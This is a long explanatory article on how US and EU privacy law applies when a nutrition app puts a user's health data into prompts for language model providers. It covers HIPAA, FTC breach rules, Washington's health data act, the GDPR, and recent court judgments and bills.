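Other companies' apps couldn't use Apple's service until recently, and Dittmar's team found no interface for them in tests that ended in early March 2026. AI Brief's *Apple takes Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026) reported in June that Apple would give eligible small developers free access to its cloud models. A small nutrition app could therefore send Anna's questions there instead of to an ordinary model API, but no health app seems to have announced using Apple's service or Google's. An app that used either one would still keep her profile in the operator's own database, where a badly written access rule could expose it.

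## US law along the path of a medical record

US health privacy law depends mainly on who holds the data, so the same blood-sugar result can have strong legal protection in a hospital's computer but much weaker protection in an app. Suppose Anna lives in Seattle and her hospital's laboratory measures her fasting blood sugar at 131 mg/dL. The result goes to the hospital's patient portal, the website where patients read their records. Anna sends it to her nutrition app, which puts it into a prompt for a model provider.

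| Who holds the result | Main laws |
|---|---|
| Hospital | HIPAA |
| Company that runs the hospital's portal | HIPAA, as the hospital's contractor |
| Nutrition app that Anna chose | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rules and Washington state law |
| Model provider the app uses | Its contract with the app operator, parts of the same FTC and state rules |
| Model provider the hospital uses | HIPAA, as the hospital's contractor |

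### The hospital and its portal

The health providers, insurers and billing clearing houses bound by HIPAA are called covered entities, and their contractors are called business associates. Anna's hospital is a covered entity, and the company that runs its portal is a business associate. Both may use Anna's result to treat her, send bills and run the hospital. They need her written authorisation to sell it or to use it for most kinds of marketing.

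Patients can't sue under HIPAA, which HHS and state attorneys general enforce, so those who want compensation have to rely on other laws. Bloomberg Law's *Oracle Health Defeats Patients’ Suit Over Google Data Sharing* (2026) describes two patients who alleged that Oracle Health had built Google's tracking technology into its patient portals and shared their health information. In April a federal judge ruled that they hadn't shown a concrete injury. Strict rules for hospitals therefore don't guarantee that patients are compensated when a contractor breaks them.

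### Sending the record to an app

HIPAA also gives Anna a right to her records, and she can have the hospital send them to an app she chooses. According to guidance from HHS, the hospital generally can't refuse if it can readily produce the data in the format the app uses. This holds even if the hospital knows that the app will share the data for research or store it without encryption. HHS suggests that the hospital warn Anna the first time she asks for an insecure transfer.

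HIPAA stops protecting the result once such an app receives it, and the hospital isn't liable if the app later leaks it, unless the hospital or someone working for it provides the app to patients. Coverage depends on whose behalf the app handles the data. HIPAA would cover an app that a maker of hospital record systems provided on behalf of a hospital, but not the same app if the company sold it to the public as a separate business. Anna might not be able to tell from the screen whether HIPAA covers her app.

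This rule makes sense because hospitals have often been slow to release records, and a hospital that could reject any app it distrusted could also reject its competitors' apps. A patient may also show a paper copy to anyone. But Anna knows whom she hands a paper copy to, while an app may pass her result to a model provider and a logging service she has never heard of.

HHS's *Important Notice Regarding Individuals’ Right of Access to Health Records* explains that in 2020 a federal court narrowed the right to send records to someone else, so that it covers only copies of an electronic health record. In November 2026, HHS completed a new rule that defines "electronic health record." Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the definition includes laboratory, imaging and billing data, so it would include Anna's blood test.

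Under the new rule, hospitals have to answer a request for records within 15 days instead of 30, with one possible 30-day extension. Transfers are free to a "personal health application", which Pennic describes as an app that the patient directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. Anna's nutrition app could be one. HIPAA doesn't protect the data inside such an app, though some users will probably think it does because the term appears in a HIPAA rule.

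The final rule came almost six years after the proposal, according to Alder's *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update* (2026). It takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July.

### One company, two sets of rules

The law firm Epstein Becker Green compares the health products that OpenAI and Anthropic launched for patients and hospitals in January 2026. OpenAI's consumer feature, Health in ChatGPT, is outside HIPAA. Its product for healthcare organisations, ChatGPT for Healthcare, has options for HIPAA compliance and lets the customer manage the encryption keys. Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare gives organisations tools for insurance approvals and medical codes, and lets consumers connect their records and wearables.

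If Anna's doctor uses the hospital's version of ChatGPT to summarise her result, OpenAI handles it under a business associate agreement with the hospital. HIPAA then limits what OpenAI may do with the result and requires it to report a breach to the hospital. HIPAA does not limit what OpenAI may do with the same result if Anna asks consumer ChatGPT about it, even if the same model answers.

Anna can't solve this by asking OpenAI for her own agreement, because the agreement has its legal effect under HIPAA only when the work is for a covered entity, and a patient isn't one. The operator of her nutrition app could sign the model provider's standard HIPAA contract and gain some useful promises, but if the operator doesn't work for a hospital or insurer, HHS can't enforce HIPAA against either company over Anna's prompt.

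Epstein Becker Green describes the consumer products' encryption, separate storage and training limits as voluntary and contractual. That is true under healthcare law, but the FTC can act against a company that breaks its promises, and some states have their own rules.

### Which apps the FTC's breach rule covers

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies outside HIPAA that offer "personal health records" to notify users, the FTC and sometimes the media after a breach. The term covers much more than online folders of medical documents. According to the FTC's *Statement of the Commission on Breaches by Health Apps* (2021), an app is a personal health record if it holds identifiable health information and can draw information from more than one source.

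Anna's app qualifies because she types her weight into it and it can also sync with a fitness tracker. Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* explains that it would qualify even if she never connected a tracker, because what matters is what the app can do. Not every source has to contain health data. The FTC gives the example of an app that takes blood-sugar values from the user and non-health information from another source, such as dates from the phone's calendar. A simple calculator that could use only what people typed into it would probably fall outside the rule.

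The FTC (2024) wrote this broad reading into the rule, effective 29 July 2024. The amendments also clarify that a "breach of security" includes unauthorised disclosures as well as hacking. If an app operator deliberately sends identifiable health data to another company without the user's authorisation, that is a breach, and the operator has to notify users.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule also restricts sharing in practice. An operator that wants to pass data to an advertiser has to get permission, notify every user of the unauthorized sharing, or break the rule. According to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Updates Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), the maximum penalty that year was $51,744 per violation. The rule also covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it could apply to a condition that an app predicted from someone's sleep.

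Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC Finalizes Expansion of Health Breach Notification Rule's Broad Applicability* (2024) criticizes the FTC for turning a narrow rule about stored records into privacy restrictions on virtually all health and wellness apps. Two of the five commissioners voted against the amendments for similar reasons. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the FTC's chair in January 2025, so the agency may not enforce the broad reading energetically.

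The rule requires companies to notify users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering a breach. If Cal AI learned of its leak on 9 March, when the data appeared online, the last day to notify users was 8 May. The rule would apply only if the data was genuine and the app could draw on several sources, as a calorie tracker probably can.

Service providers have a smaller duty. If a model provider stored Anna's prompts for her app and lost them, it would have to tell the app operator, and the operator would have to tell Anna.

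### GoodRx, Premom and BetterHelp

The FTC didn't enforce the breach rule for more than a decade. Its first case, in February 2023, was against GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription medicines. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised users it would never share their health information with advertisers, then sent details of their medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. GoodRx paid $1.5 million and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. Venable's *FTC Announces Final Changes to Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024) lists GoodRx among the enforcement actions that came before the amendments.

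The next case, in May 2023, was against Premom, an app for tracking ovulation. According to the FTC, the app sent Google and the marketing company AppsFlyer records of what users did, with labels that revealed facts about fertility and pregnancy. Premom had told users that it shared only data that couldn't identify them. Its owner paid $100,000 to the federal government and another $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia.

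The FTC can act without the breach rule because the FTC Act bans unfair and deceptive practices in almost any business. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp, an online therapy service, promised to keep health data private but gave email addresses and information from its intake questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and other advertising companies. BetterHelp agreed in March 2023 to pay $7.8 million for refunds to customers.

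The payments were small. GoodRx's penalty came to less than three cents for each of its more than 55 million users and visitors over the period. The bans on future sharing probably matter more to the companies.

All three cases concerned advertising, and none involved a language model. An app operator that clearly tells users it sends their profile to a model provider, which only uses it to write answers, is in a much better position than GoodRx was. An operator that promises "your health data never leaves this app" and then sends it to OpenAI with every question could face the same accusation of deception as BetterHelp. Many situations between these two are unclear, partly because the FTC decided not to define "authorisation". For example, a disclosure deep in a privacy policy might or might not be enough.

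### Consent in Washington state

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) was written for data that HIPAA does not cover. It applies to "consumer health data", meaning personal information that identifies someone's past, present or future health. This includes diagnoses, medicines, symptoms, measurements and health facts that a company infers from other data. The act protects Washington State residents and people whose data a company collects in the state. HIPAA data is exempt, so Anna's blood-sugar result comes under the act only after it leaves the hospital.

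Small companies have to comply too. The act gave them three extra months, until 30 June 2024.

A company may collect health data only with the person's consent for a specific purpose, or as far as necessary to provide a product or service the person has requested. Sharing the data with a third party requires separate consent, unless the sharing is necessary to provide the requested product or service. Consent must be a clear, opt-in act. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count, and neither does agreement obtained through deceptive design.

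Selling the data requires a signed authorisation that names the buyer and expires after a year. A company that buys the whole business, as MyFitnessPal bought Cal AI, can receive the data without that authorisation, provided it follows the act.

Under the act, an operator isn't "sharing" data when it gives the data to a processor (a company that handles data on its behalf), as long as this fits the purpose it disclosed when it collected the data. The processor must have a binding contract and follow the operator's instructions. If it departs from them, the act treats it as though it had collected the data for itself.

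### Anna's prompt under the Washington act

Whether the act treats a model provider as a processor depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Likely position under the act |
|---|---|
| The app uses a paid API, and the contract limits the provider to the operator's instructions | Processor, so no separate consent for sharing |
| The app uses a free API tier, and the provider may improve its products with the prompts | Probably not a processor for that use, so Anna has to consent separately |
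| Anna asks consumer ChatGPT herself | OpenAI decides how to use the data and has the full duties |
| The phone queries a private drug database that has no contract with the operator | Sharing, since an IP address counts as personal information |

In the last case, the operator could argue that the lookup is necessary for the service Anna requested. The argument is weak if the app could have sent the query through its own server.

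The processor exception doesn't make the whole prompt legal. The act defines "collect" to include processing data in any manner, and mentioning Anna's sertraline in a prompt is processing. The operator therefore needs her consent unless the service requires the data. Answering a question about a snack bar doesn't require knowing about her sertraline, her penicillin allergy or her name. The operator could argue that Anna requested a personal nutrition adviser rather than a single answer, and that an adviser needs to know her history. No court seems to have decided which reading is right.

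Most operators can avoid the argument with a consent screen. If Anna ticks a box next to "use my whole profile to personalise answers", the operator has her consent for that purpose and can send all twelve personal fields every time. The act makes oversharing harder to hide but doesn't prevent it once a user has agreed.

The act also covers the prompt if the company replaces Anna's name with a code, because personal information includes data linked to a persistent identifier. For data to count as de-identified, the company must take reasonable steps to prevent anyone from linking it to a person, publicly promise not to try to make that link, and require recipients by contract to do the same.

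Anna can ask who has received her data and get a list of third parties with contact details. But the act's definition of a third party excludes processors, so a complete list can omit the model provider. An operator that wants users to know where their prompts go has to name the provider voluntarily.

Anna's right to deletion also covers data the operator has shared. The operator has 45 days to comply, or 90 if it can justify an extension. It must notify every processor and third party that received the data, and they must delete it too. Copies in backups can remain for up to six months. A model provider's ordinary 30-day log of her last prompt would probably expire before the operator's deadline, but a logging service that keeps prompts for a year would have to delete hers.

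Text flagged by an automatic check is a harder case because Anthropic may keep it for up to two years. The act lets companies use data to prevent or investigate illegal or malicious activity, but they must show that the exception applies. Asking about a dangerous number of sertraline tablets is neither illegal nor malicious. A federal court's preservation order, like the one against OpenAI in 2025, would override the state's deletion right.

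### Who can sue

According to *Protecting Washingtonians Personal Health Data and Privacy*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, any violation of the act automatically violates the state's Consumer Protection Act. The attorney general and private individuals can sue.

Privacy + Security Academy's *The Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) warned that vague terms, sweeping scope and private lawsuits would make the act extraordinarily risky for businesses. The argument over Anna's sertraline shows that the act is vague. But a private plaintiff under the Consumer Protection Act has to show an injury to their business or property. If Anna's app exposed her depression, her embarrassment wouldn't count, though a lost job might. A court can triple her damages, but only up to $25,000.

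Businesses seem to have faced far fewer lawsuits than they feared. The first class action, *Maxwell v. Amazon.com*, began in February 2025 and concerns location data that Amazon allegedly collected through software inside other companies' apps. No case since then seems to involve a language model prompt, so operators still don't know how a court would treat such prompts.

Nevada has a similar law, which took effect on 31 March 2024, the same day as the main duties of Washington's. It also requires consent to collect more data than the requested service needs, and separate consent to share it. But it covers only data that a company uses to identify someone's health status, so a grocery app that stores purchases of sugar-free biscuits without drawing conclusions from them would have a better defence there. Individuals can't sue under Nevada's law, so if Anna moved to Las Vegas, she would depend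 on the state's attorney general to enforce her rights.

### When a company changes its terms

OpenAI's health notice of 19 November is a useful test of these laws because it allows model training on chats about connected records, which the company had ruled out in July. OpenAI acknowledges in the notice that some of this information may be consumer health data under the Washington and Nevada laws.

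Washington's act requires a company to disclose any purpose missing from its health privacy policy, and get the person's affirmative consent, before using health data for that purpose. If Anna connected her hospital in August, training on her chats in December would be a new purpose. Neither a training setting that was already on nor an email about the change would be a clear opt-in act, so OpenAI would seem to need new consent from her. It may have asked Washington users for that consent, or it may argue that its general privacy policy already covered training, but the notice mentions only the setting.

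The FTC could take a similar view under its ban on unfair and deceptive practices. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics, of collecting data under a promise not to share it, then changing its policy and renting out data it had already collected. In 2024 the agency warned AI companies against quietly rewriting their terms to allow such uses. Applying new terms to old chats is therefore riskier than applying them to chats that begin after a clear notice.

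The breach rule would probably not help Anna, because training inside OpenAI doesn't by itself disclose anything to another company. HIPAA wouldn't help either. If Anna lived in a state without a health data law, she could turn only to the FTC, which can't act for each user and takes few cases.

### Are records safer inside HIPAA?

Privacy groups criticised ChatGPT's health feature as soon as it appeared. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* quotes Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, who pointed out that the country has no general privacy law. He argued that each company sets its own rules for health data and that poor rules can put people in danger.

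The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another advocacy group, made the same case in July. Its *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) reprints part of a news article and quotes EPIC lawyer Sara Geoghegan, who called the loss of HIPAA protection "dangerous". The article adds that OpenAI can update its terms at any time, and OpenAI did so four months later. The article also warns that lawyers in a civil case can obtain chats more easily than hospital records. For hospital records, HIPAA generally requires a court order, or assurances that the patient has been notified or that a protective order will limit the use of the record. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for a legal privilege for sensitive health conversations, which would be a good protection but doesn't exist yet.

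The GoodRx case shows that the FTC can punish companies for disclosing health data to advertisers without users' authorisation, so the article overstates its case when it claims that no comparable federal rule would stop OpenAI from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. OpenAI also promises not to sell personal data, so a sale would be deceptive. The FTC rule is weaker in that it allows the sale if the user authorises it, while HIPAA and Washington's act set detailed conditions for a valid authorisation.

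Jill DeGraff, who leads regulatory affairs at OpenAI's partner b.well, replied in *With New Tech Comes Curiosity and Questions* that consumers can be better off outside HIPAA. DeGraff argues that state laws let people delete their data, withdraw consent and refuse sharing. HIPAA gives patients no general right to make a hospital delete a record. California also lets people stop a company from selling or sharing their data, and Washington requires opt-in consent.

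DeGraff is right about Washington, where Anna has rights over her app that she doesn't have over her hospital. But the argument is much weaker in the many states without such a law, and California's right to opt out helps only people who use it. DeGraff's company also earns money by moving records into apps. HIPAA gives patients few choices but sets the same minimum everywhere, while outside HIPAA protection depends on where someone lives and whether they find the right setting.

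DeGraff also wants apps to explain, before asking for consent, which intermediary will fetch the records and why. OpenAI's current health notice names no intermediary, so it falls short of the standard OpenAI's partner proposed.

### Bills in Congress and the states

The main federal proposal is the Health Information Privacy Reform Act, which Senator Bill Cassidy introduced in November 2025. *The Senate Rewrote HIPRA*, by Sahha, a company that supplies health data software to apps, quotes the version that a Senate committee approved 22–0 on 30 July 2026. The bill would give HHS 18 months to write privacy, security and breach rules for health data outside HIPAA, with protections at least equal to HIPAA's.

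A separate section on AI would give HHS a year to write regulations on how HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard applies to data used to train or operate a model, among other uses. The standard limits an organisation to the data that a purpose requires. Sending a prompt is part of operating a model, so the regulations could bar an app from including Anna's sertraline use with her snack question if the answer doesn't require it. Sahha reads the text this way, and the wording supports it, but HHS would decide the details.

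The committee also added a ban on giving health data to government agencies unless a warrant, subpoena, court order or similar legal demand compels disclosure. OpenAI's notice is looser because it allows disclosures that the company believes in good faith are required by law.

However, the committee removed a duty that would have applied without waiting for new regulations. Under the original bill, an app that generated wellness data, including step counts, would have had to tell people beforehand, in plain language, that HIPAA wouldn't protect it, and let them opt out. Sahha calls the deletion the most consequential change for consumer health products. The warning would have told Anna that her nutrition app wasn't under the same rules as her hospital, though it wouldn't have limited what the app could put into a prompt.

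Johnson (2026) reported in August, in *Bill Seeking HIPAA-like Protections for Consumer Health Data Advanced by Senate Committee*, that the bill went to the full Senate after the committee's vote. It doesn't appear to have become law. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Another federal proposal, from June, would ban the sale of health and location data that people enter into AI systems, according to *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026). The ban would stop a chatbot company from selling Anna's questions to a data broker. It probably wouldn't stop an app from sending them to a model provider that it pays for answers, because the app isn't selling the data.

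Some states are acting on their own. Utah has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025, with limits on advertising and on the use and sale of personal information. New York's legislature passed a Health Information Privacy Act, and the New York Civil Liberties Union's campaign page *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* urges Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it. Hochul vetoed an earlier version in December 2025 and had not yet decided on the new one as of September 2026.

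### The federal campaign to move records into apps

While these bills are pending, the federal government is encouraging patients to put their records into apps. CMS (2025) announced the campaign in July 2025 with pledges from more than 60 companies, and 21 data networks promised to meet its standards for exchanging records. Medical Economics' *White House and CMS tap Amazon, Apple, Google and other tech giants* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters. About six months later, the trade site Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 600 organisations had joined. The 2026 goals included apps for diabetes and obesity and conversational AI for Medicare patients, so Anna's app is close to what the campaign promotes.

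The pledge is voluntary. The FTC might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but that wouldn't apply to a company that never made a specific promise about prompts. In CBS News' *Top tech companies to work with Trump administration*, the physician Céline Gounder warned that doctors face tight rules on medical information while many apps make money by selling it. Her point applies mostly to apps with advertising, but users can't easily tell which apps those are.

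Industry has also had unusual access to the officials who set the rules. Officials used a chat workspace run by CMS to invite companies to a February meeting about health chatbots, according to *AI, Tech Leaders Are Lobbying Trump Health Officials* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026). The Food and Drug Administration held the meeting without inviting the public or listing it on its calendar, and representatives of at least 35 industry organisations attended. The agency had asked companies to explain how their products access patients' medical information. Regulators need to learn this, but no patients or privacy groups could hear the answers or question them.

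The new HIPAA rule supports the campaign by making transfers faster and free. *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps* (Hughes, 2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who runs the HHS office that enforces HIPAA, is convinced the rule will improve data sharing and care coordination. In Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), b.well's founder Kristen Valdes and the health technology specialist Lisa Bari also welcome the rule and ask for simpler identity checks and records that AI can use.

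Hospitals have until mid-July 2027 to meet the new requirements. If this Congress passed Cassidy's bill on its last day, HHS would have until July 2028 to write privacy rules for the apps that receive the records.

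## European law and prompts without names

If Anna lived in Hamburg instead of Seattle, a single privacy law would cover her blood-sugar result in the hospital's computer, in her nutrition app and at the model provider. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any organisation that handles personal data, including companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Personal data means information about a person whom somebody can identify, directly or indirectly. An operator that deletes Anna's name might argue that her prompt is no longer personal data and that the GDPR doesn't apply to it. Two recent judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) help show when that argument works.

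### What the GDPR requires of Anna's app

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For Anna's prompt, the controller is the app operator. A model provider that only follows the operator's instructions is a processor, as it would be under Washington's act.

Health data is one of the GDPR's "special categories", along with religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Organisations may not process it unless an exception applies. One exception covers medical care under a contract with a health professional, but a nutrition app with no such professional can't rely on it. The operator therefore needs Anna's explicit consent to a specific purpose, after a clear explanation.

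Even if the user has agreed to share more, the principle of data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. In Washington, Anna's tick next to "use my whole profile" lets the operator send all twelve personal fields, but in Hamburg the operator would still have to justify mentioning her penicillin allergy in a question about a snack bar. Fines for breaking this principle can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

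The operator also needs a contract that requires the provider to follow the operator's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and delete or return it when the service ends. The provider needs the operator's permission to bring in other companies, so an operator that uses a model router has to know which providers may receive the prompt. A provider that uses the prompts to improve its own products is a controller for that purpose and needs its own exception for health data. This is probably one reason why Google's 2025 terms require the paid tier for apps offered in Europe.

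A processor may depart from its instructions only if EU law or a member state's law requires it to. The 2025 US order to preserve deleted logs was not made under either, but it required OpenAI to keep API prompts that European operators may have told it to delete.

Before an operator processes health data on a large scale, it has to write an impact assessment that describes the processing, explains why it is necessary and sets out the risks and safeguards. If a high risk remains, the operator has to consult its data protection authority before it starts. A proper assessment would cover the logging service, the lookup databases and any copy made for analysts, since the intruder at Yazio got in through such a copy. But operators don't have to publish their assessments, so Anna couldn't read the one for her app.

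Sending the prompt to a US provider is also a transfer outside the EU. The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, adopted in 2023, allows personal data to go to US companies that certify that they follow its rules. For other companies, operators mostly rely on standard contract clauses approved by the European Commission. The CJEU struck down two earlier arrangements with the US, in 2015 and 2020. A challenge to the current one failed at the EU's General Court in September 2025, but the challenger appealed, so a careful operator would also sign the clauses or choose a provider that processes prompts in Europe.

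### A pharmacy order as health data

The first judgment, the CJEU's *ND v DR* (2024), is better known as Lindenapotheke, after a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. Customers entered their name, delivery address and details about the medicine. A competing pharmacist sued because customers couldn't give prior consent to the use of their health data. The medicines needed no prescription, so a buyer might have ordered them for somebody else.

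The Court held that the orders were health data anyway, because someone could work out information about a person's health from them "by means of an intellectual operation involving collation or deduction". The conclusion doesn't have to be certain or even correct, and it doesn't matter whether the seller wants to draw it. It can also concern someone other than the customer, such as a relative. The Court's adviser, the Advocate General, had taken the opposite view, as Bird & Bird's *Feeling unwell after the CJEU's Lindenapotheke decision* explains.

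The same reasoning easily applies to drug lookups, even though they aren't purchases. When Anna looks up metformin, her app links a medicine and its use to an account holder, as the pharmacy did. Her search for a prenatal vitamin for her sister is also health data, even though the obvious conclusion, that Anna is pregnant, is false.

| Query | Likely position under the GDPR |
|---|---|
| Metformin, stored with Anna's account | Health data for the app operator |
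| Metformin, sent from her phone to a drug database | Health data for the database operator if it has a lawful way to link the IP address to her |
| Metformin, sent through the app's server with other users' queries | Health data for the app operator, probably not personal data for the database operator |
| Prenatal vitamin for her sister, stored with Anna's account | Health data for the app operator |
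| One scan of the snack bar, stored with Anna's account | Personal data, probably not health data |

The second row follows from the 2016 *Breyer* judgment, in which the CJEU treated IP addresses as personal data for a website operator that had legal means of identifying visitors through their internet providers. The app operator doesn't escape responsibility just because the phone sent the query. In 2019 the Court held that a website that embeds another company's code shares responsibility for the data the code collects and transmits.

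The last row is less certain. If health data includes any fact that allows a deduction about health, a supermarket receipt might qualify. However, the Court relied on the link between a medicine and its therapeutic uses, and a snack bar has no therapeutic use. But a year of scans in an app for diabetics would support much firmer conclusions. Nevada's law would exempt a company that doesn't draw those conclusions, while under the GDPR the company's intentions make no difference.

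The judgment also allows EU countries to let competitors sue over GDPR breaches under their laws on unfair business practices. A rival nutrition app in Germany could therefore sue Anna's operator for missing consent, even if no user complained. Anna could also claim compensation, which under the GDPR covers non-material damage. Her distress at the exposure of her depression could therefore count in Hamburg, though it wouldn't in Washington.

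### Comments with codes instead of names

The second judgment arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. In 2018 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation, and 2,855 people sent 23,822 comments. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code that only it could link to the author. It then sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank.

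The SRB's privacy notice hadn't mentioned Deloitte. Five complaints followed, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, reprimanded the SRB. The SRB replied that the coded comments weren't personal data for Deloitte, so the notice hadn't needed to mention it.

In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the CJEU accepted part of the SRB's argument. The case came under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The coded comments that the SRB had sent to Deloitte remained personal data for the SRB, because it held the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the people who wrote them in any other way, such as by cross-checking with other information. The risk of identification has to be insignificant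 in practice, either because the law prohibits identification or because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions and sent the case back to the General Court.

However, the SRB lost on the privacy notice. The duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when the controller collects it, so it depends on whether the controller can identify those people at that point.

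The operator of Anna's app therefore has to tell her about the model provider, at least as a category of recipient, before it collects her data, even if it plans to remove her name. Processors count as recipients, so the operator can't omit the provider here, although it could omit it from the list Anna can request in Washington. The Court made the validity of consent depend partly on whether the person had this information, so an operator that relies on consent and doesn't disclose the provider could lose the legal basis for the whole service. In an earlier case in 2023, the CJEU held that a person who asks for access to their data can generally learn the recipients' actual names.

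### Can a model provider identify Anna?

If the operator replaces Anna's name and account number with a random code and keeps the key, there is a reasonable case that the prompts aren't personal data for the provider. The provider has no key and no patient register, so it can only narrow her down to about 2,000 women. The contract can prohibit attempts to identify users, and the GDPR would prohibit them too, because the provider would be handling health data without an exception. The provider also has little reason to look for one woman among millions of users.

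But Deloitte's comments were much less revealing than a health app's prompts.

| | Deloitte | Anna's model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Selected comments about the valuation of a bank | Health details and whatever Anna types |
| Code | A new one for each comment | Often the same one for every prompt |
| Amount | 1,104 comments from many people | About 90 prompts a month from Anna alone |
| Other data about the person | No access to the SRB's registration data | Possibly a consumer chatbot account |

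The second row is important because a new code for each comment doesn't show which comments have the same author, but a fixed user code lets the provider link Anna's prompts to each other. In Wang and colleagues' hospital experiment, where the attacker had a full patient register, linking visits made many more patients identifiable.

The risk in the last row arises with any provider that also runs a chatbot. If Anna once asked ChatGPT about her readings of 148, 139 and 131 mg/dL, and her app uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI could hold the same three numbers under both her email address and the app's code for her. A text search would connect the two records. The provider may have promised not to run such a search, but the Court's conditions concern what a recipient is able to do.

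The case that Anna is identifiable is weak for a single prompt that mentions only a condition affecting blood sugar, because millions of people have such a condition. It is stronger for a month of full prompts under one code.

### The rule for processors

In the usual arrangement, the operator's contract may decide the matter instead. The EDPS had argued that Deloitte worked for the SRB under a contract, so the two shouldn't be assessed separately. The CJEU didn't need to rule on this. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025) notes in *Between Nuance and Caution* that the UK's data protection regulator already excludes processors from the approach of assessing each recipient separately.

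The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took the same position in July 2026. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. But according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor. Under this rule, Anna's coded prompts are personal data for a provider that works on the operator's instructions, however hard it would be for the provider to identify her.

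Oddly, under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a provider that accepts a strict contract has to follow the GDPR, while one that uses the prompts for its own purposes can still argue that it can't identify anyone. The rule is still sensible, because otherwise an operator could take data out of the law by paying someone else to process it. The guidelines aren't final, since the EDPB was taking comments until 30 October, and courts don't have to follow them.

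The recipient's own ability to identify people still matters when a provider keeps data for itself. If Anthropic keeps a flagged prompt to protect its own service, it may be a controller for that copy. If the copy isn't personal data in Anthropic's hands, Anna has no right to make Anthropic delete it. Stalla-Bourdillon adds that sending the data abroad would then not be a restricted transfer either, although the sender would probably still need a contract that imposes safeguards.

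Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) explains the draft's three tests for anonymous data:

- No combination of details in the data is unique to one person.
- Nobody can link a record to another dataset's record about the same person.
- The data doesn't support specific conclusions that could affect the person's rights or interests.

Data that meets all three criteria counts as anonymous, and anything else needs further analysis. Anna's full prompt fails each criterion if she is identifiable. The combination of her three test dates is probably unique, a laboratory could match the dates to its records, and sertraline suggests depression. A prompt that asks how someone with high blood sugar should eat a bar with 14 g of sugar would probably meet all three.

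The draft also gives promises less weight than many contracts do. A contractual ban on identifying people doesn't count as a legal ban, because the parties can change or ignore it, and the recipient's lack of motive is hard to prove. Stephenson Harwood expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper, so an assessment that was right in 2026 could be wrong two years later.

### The proposal to narrow the definition

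In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, data would not have been personal for an organisation merely because someone else could identify the person it described. Anna's provider could have relied on this directly.

White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that from February 2026 EU governments opposed the new definition of personal data, with support from the EDPB and the EDPS. The head of the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, warned that the change would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data". Part of the idea returned in a later draft. According to Tar (2026), in *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*, the September text left the general definition unchanged but added that coded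 data isn't personal for an organisation that can't identify the individual.

On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on a position that keeps the definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the EDPB would advise on how to apply such techniques consistently, and that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the text. Neither White nor Rudl mentions the September sentence on coded data. If that sentence survived, it would mostly confirm the SRB judgment, and much would depend on how the final law treats processors.

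The Council's position may affect Anna more through its rules on training. Companies could train AI on personal data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" and let people object. White adds that the text allows training on sensitive data, with safeguards.

None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 the GDPR's existing definition of personal data still applies, as the CJEU interprets it. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and only then can negotiations with the Council begin. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had proposed to the privacy rules alone.

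### Regulators and health chatbots

In July 2025, Italy's data protection authority warned people about uploading blood tests and X-rays to AI services for interpretation, and advised them to check whether the service deletes the files or keeps them for training. This is sound advice for people who upload files to ChatGPT themselves, but it doesn't help someone whose app adds the results to the prompt.

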